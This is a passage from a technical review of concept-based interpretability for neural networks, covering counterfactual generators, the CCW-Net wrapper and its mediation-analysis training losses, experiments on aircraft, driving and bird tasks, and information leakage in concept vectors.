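2. A second network receives z, the predicted concepts and class, and a requested class. It outputs a new code, z′.
3. The same concept and class predictors turn z′ into counterfactual concepts and their class.

During training, the program picks a random target class for each picture. It penalises counterfactuals that miss that class and keeps z′ close to z so that few concepts change.

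This is a search for the smallest change, but training the model to do it also altered the model's concept effects. In one test, the model had to detect whether a picture contained a square or a heart. The objects were green in 85 percent of the pictures with either shape, and red or blue in 85 percent of the rest. When Dominici and colleagues added a counterfactual generator to a finished bottleneck model, colour had an average effect of 0.17, about the same as each shape. When they trained the two together, the effect of colour fell to 0.02 and those of the three shapes rose to between 0.18 and 0.32. They conclude that joint training makes the model ignore misleading concepts, but the effect of having two objects in the picture, which is also irrelevant to the task, rose from 0.04 to 0.16.

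On photographs of 200 bird species, 99 percent of the model's counterfactuals reached the requested class, compared with 66 to 95 percent for four generators added afterwards. The model took a few seconds, while the slower generators took up to a few hours.

### One vector per concept

A model can predict concepts accurately and still make little use of them. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, the source of the example about the cardinal's crest, presents a design that is meant to prevent this. The design, CCW-Net, is a wrapper around an existing network:

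input → frozen network → concept vectors → output head → prediction

The network keeps its original weights, and an encoder turns the numbers in its last internal layer into one vector per concept. The vector's length, between 0 and 1, indicates whether the concept is present, and its direction can represent how the concept appears in that input. The output head receives only these vectors.

The head transforms the vectors and then computes their weighted average. A zero vector adds nothing to the average but still receives some of the weight. If one concept is absent and the only other concept has an attention score of 1, the absent concept gets 1/(1 + e) = 27 percent of the weight and the other gets 73 percent. Setting a concept to zero is therefore not quite the same as deleting it, because it still reduces the weight on the other concepts.

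### Mediation analysis as a training objective

Mediation analysis divides an effect into the parts that pass through different mediators:

total effect = direct effect + sum of the effects through each mediator + interactions

Epidemiologists and economists use mediation analysis to analyse data about the world. In CCW-Net, the concept vectors are the mediators, and the direct effect is zero because the input affects the prediction only through them. The researchers can also set the vectors to any value, so they can train the network until the effects divide the way they want. To do this, they add three main penalties to the usual ones for wrong predictions and wrong concepts.

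Let M be all the concept vectors for an input, h the output head, h(0) its output when every vector is zero, and h(Mⱼ alone) its output when only concept j is switched on. The necessity term penalises any effect of concepts that are absent. The program replaces the vector of an absent concept with a vector M̃ⱼ that marks it as present, and measures how much the output changes:

necessity loss = Σ over absent concepts ‖ h(M with M̃ⱼ) − h(M) ‖²

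The sufficiency term requires the contributions of the present concepts to add up to the correct output, Y:

sufficiency loss = ‖ h(0) + Σ over present concepts [ h(Mⱼ alone) − h(0) ] − Y ‖²

The independence term penalises interactions, so that the separate contributions of all the concepts add up to their joint effect:

independence loss = ‖ [ h(M) − h(0) ] − Σ over all concepts [ h(Mⱼ alone) − h(0) ] ‖²

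Suppose the correct output is 0.8 and h(0) is 0. One present concept alone gives 0.3 and another gives 0.5, but together they give 0.7. The sufficiency loss is zero because 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, and the independence loss is (0.7 − 0.8)² = 0.01. An optional fourth term requires each present concept to contribute at least an equal share, so that one concept cannot account for the whole effect.

The necessity term needs a vector that nobody can observe, such as the "climb" vector of an aircraft that is diving. The researchers draw it from a normalising flow, a network that turns random numbers into realistic vectors and can also run in reverse. They first train the wrapper without the causal terms, then fit a flow for each concept to the wrapper's vectors, giving each flow the input and the concept's label. To obtain a counterfactual vector, the program flips the label, draws random numbers and runs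 the flow. It does this eight times per concept at each training step, and refits the flows regularly as the encoder changes.

The necessity term pushes the effect of adding an absent concept towards zero. This is a problem for counterfactual explanation, because that effect is exactly what someone is asking about when they ask what the model would have predicted if the concept had been present. In a well-trained wrapper, adding a "climb" vector to a diving aircraft should do almost nothing, even though "climb" helps to control every aircraft that is climbing.

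The term's requirements are also hard to satisfy together. A climbing aircraft with an added "dive" vector should keep climbing, and a diving aircraft with an added "climb" vector should keep diving. Both vectors are switched on in both cases, so the head can tell the cases apart only if the vectors contain more information than the concepts' labels. This may be why the causal terms helped when each vector had 16 numbers but made little difference when it had one.

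### Aircraft, cars and birds

The researchers tested CCW-Net on three tasks. In a flight simulator, it controls the pitch and roll of an aircraft that follows another. The four concepts are lead pursuit, lag pursuit, climb and dive, and one from each pair is always present. In a driving game, the concepts are left, right and straight. The third task is to recognise 200 bird species from photographs using 112 attributes.

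For the first two tasks, they compared CCW-Net with CW-Net, an earlier wrapper from Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues' *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024). CW-Net uses one number per concept and no causal terms. The table gives the share of the concepts' effect on the output that comes from concepts present in the input. Ideally, this share is 100 percent.

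| Task | Model | Share from present concepts | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | CCW-Net | 94.5% | 0.125 |
| Aircraft | CCW-Net without causal terms | 88.1% | 0.124 |
| Aircraft | CW-Net | 50.0% | 0.122 |
| Driving | CCW-Net | 89.8% | 0.0419 |
| Driving | CCW-Net without causal terms | 87.5% | 0.0419 |
| Driving | CW-Net | 33.1% | 0.0015 |
| Birds | CCW-Net without causal terms | 91.3% | Not reported |
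| Birds | Concept bottleneck model | 41.6% | Not reported |

The causal terms raised the share by 6.4 percentage points for the aircraft, with almost no loss of accuracy. The 2.3-point gain for driving is within the margin of error. Most of the advantage over CW-Net comes from the architecture.

That architecture was less accurate in the driving game. The typical error (root mean squared error) was about 0.20 for CCW-Net and 0.04 for CW-Net, on a steering scale from −1 to 1. The researchers watched both models drive and report that both could complete the task. This version of CCW-Net used one number per concept. With 16 numbers per concept, the typical error fell to about 0.06, but the share from present concepts also fell, to 71.9 percent.

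The bird experiment did not test the causal terms, because the researchers left them out. The researchers also do not report how often either model named the right species, and the frozen network had already been trained on about 80 percent of the test photographs. The concept bottleneck's 41.6 percent is better than it looks, because only about 7 of the 112 attributes are present in a typical photograph. Each present attribute therefore had about eleven times the effect of an absent one. The bottleneck's training also gave the concept labels a hundredth of the weight they had in CCW-Net's training, which may explain part of the difference between the two models.

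The best evidence for the causal terms comes from a placebo concept that the researchers added to the aircraft task. The placebo carried 98 percent of the effect without the causal terms and 28 percent with them, which is still a lot for a concept that should do nothing. Wrong labels were also harmful. In a version with a larger encoder, making 10 percent of the labels wrong reduced the share that came from present concepts from 97.3 to 71.6 percent but hardly changed concept accuracy.

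### What the percentage measures

For the aircraft, the researchers calculate the shares from similar test cases that differ in one concept, such as a climb and a dive that are both in lead pursuit. They exchange the concept vectors step by step and average the resulting changes in output over all possible orders. Lead pursuit is credited with the change caused by its vector even though it is present in both cases, so the shares are not the effects of switching concepts on and off.

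The 94.5 percent therefore refers to changes within a concept, such as from one kind of lead pursuit to another, and not to the effect on the output of changing lead pursuit to lag pursuit. If each vector depended only on its concept's label, all the within-concept effects would be zero and the percentage would be undefined.

The measure also varies between tasks. In the driving game, where only one concept is present at a time, the effect attributed to that concept is the joint effect of its own vector and the one that replaces it. For the birds, the researchers set each attribute to absent in turn and compare the sizes of the resulting changes. The three percentages are therefore not directly comparable, and none gives the size or direction of an effect.

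### From the vector to the photograph

The researchers state that their effects hold inside the wrapper and make no claim about changes to the input. Suppose a wrapper's score for "cardinal" is 0.6 × crest + 0.3 × red plumage. Setting the crest from 1 to 0 inside the wrapper lowers the score by 0.6. But if the encoder infers the crest partly from the rest of the bird, removing the crest from the photograph may lower the crest value only to 0.7 and the score by 0.18. The edit could also change the plumage value.

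Concept bottleneck models can infer a concept from unrelated parts of an image. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) covered parts of birds in photographs from the same collection. Covering the relevant part changed a concept's score by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. A model could still predict the tail's colour when the tail was hidden, and Raman and colleagues attribute this to the model's use of the body and head. They did not test CCW-Net, but its bird attributes also come from labels assigned to whole species, so an encoder can predict them well by recognising the species.

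An investigator could find out how far the two effects differ by editing the crest in a sample of photographs, running the wrapper on them and comparing the results with those from changing the vector. This would again require good edits, but only for the sample.

The effects read from CCW-Net may also differ from those in the original network, because CCW-Net uses that network's internal features but replaces its final layer with a new encoder and head. Causal proxy models have the same limitation.

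This objection doesn't apply if people use the wrapper itself as the model. Kenny and colleagues let CW-Net drive a real car, and in driving tests it scored within 1 percent of the original planner. According to Kenny, quoted in MIT News, real-time explanations let people test the system during deployment. But CW-Net's concepts were right only 54 percent of the time, and CCW-Net has controlled only simulated vehicles. Even in a deployed wrapper, a "pedestrian" vector may affect braking differently from a pedestrian on the road.

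### What else a concept vector contains

A concept's numbers may also contain information unrelated to the concept, which researchers call leakage. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out that training requires these numbers to predict the concept but does not stop them from encoding other information. Changing the numbers may then change that information too, just as concept erasure can damage more than its target.

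Almudévar and colleagues tested models that had to name an object's shape from concepts that barely predicted it. An ordinary bottleneck model was still right 99.9 percent of the time, so extra information about the shape must have leaked through. They then trained the numbers for each concept towards fixed values, such as 3 for present and −3 for absent, so that pictures with the same concept label would have the same numbers. With the strictest setting, the leakage disappeared and accuracy fell to 24.9 percent. For birds, accuracy fell only from 77.6 to 73.5 percent, although some leakage remained.

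Leakage is hard to notice because it does not make predictions worse, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) explains. One way to detect it is to predict the class using only the concepts least related to that class. If the model's concept scores predict the class better than the true concept labels do, the scores contain extra information.

Giving each concept a vector allows more leakage. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures leakage as how much more a predicted concept reveals about the class than its true value does. Leakage was 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck and 0.098 for a model with a vector per concept. A third model scored only 0.002, but it predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts, so low leakage does not show that a model uses its concepts.

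Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are usually incomplete. With only 22 concepts for the birds, a model without leakage was right 47.6 percent of the time, while a model that also had 500 unlabelled numbers was right 73.3 percent of the time. Espinosa Zarlenga trained the second model to predict well when all the concepts were set to their true values, and it still responded to changes in them. The second model's five largest weights for each species included, on average, 4.3 of the five concepts that mattered most to the model without leakage.

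This arrangement is safer for measuring concept effects because the extra information is kept in separate numbers, which stay the same when a concept changes. In CCW-Net, the direction of a concept's own vector can contain that extra information. The direction of a "climb" vector might express how steep the climb is, which belongs to the concept, but it might also express the aircraft's speed. Setting the vector to zero removes both, so the measured effect of climbing includes some of the effect of speed. An investigator could check for this by training a small network to predict speed from the "climb" vector and comparing its accuracy with that of a network given only the concept labels.
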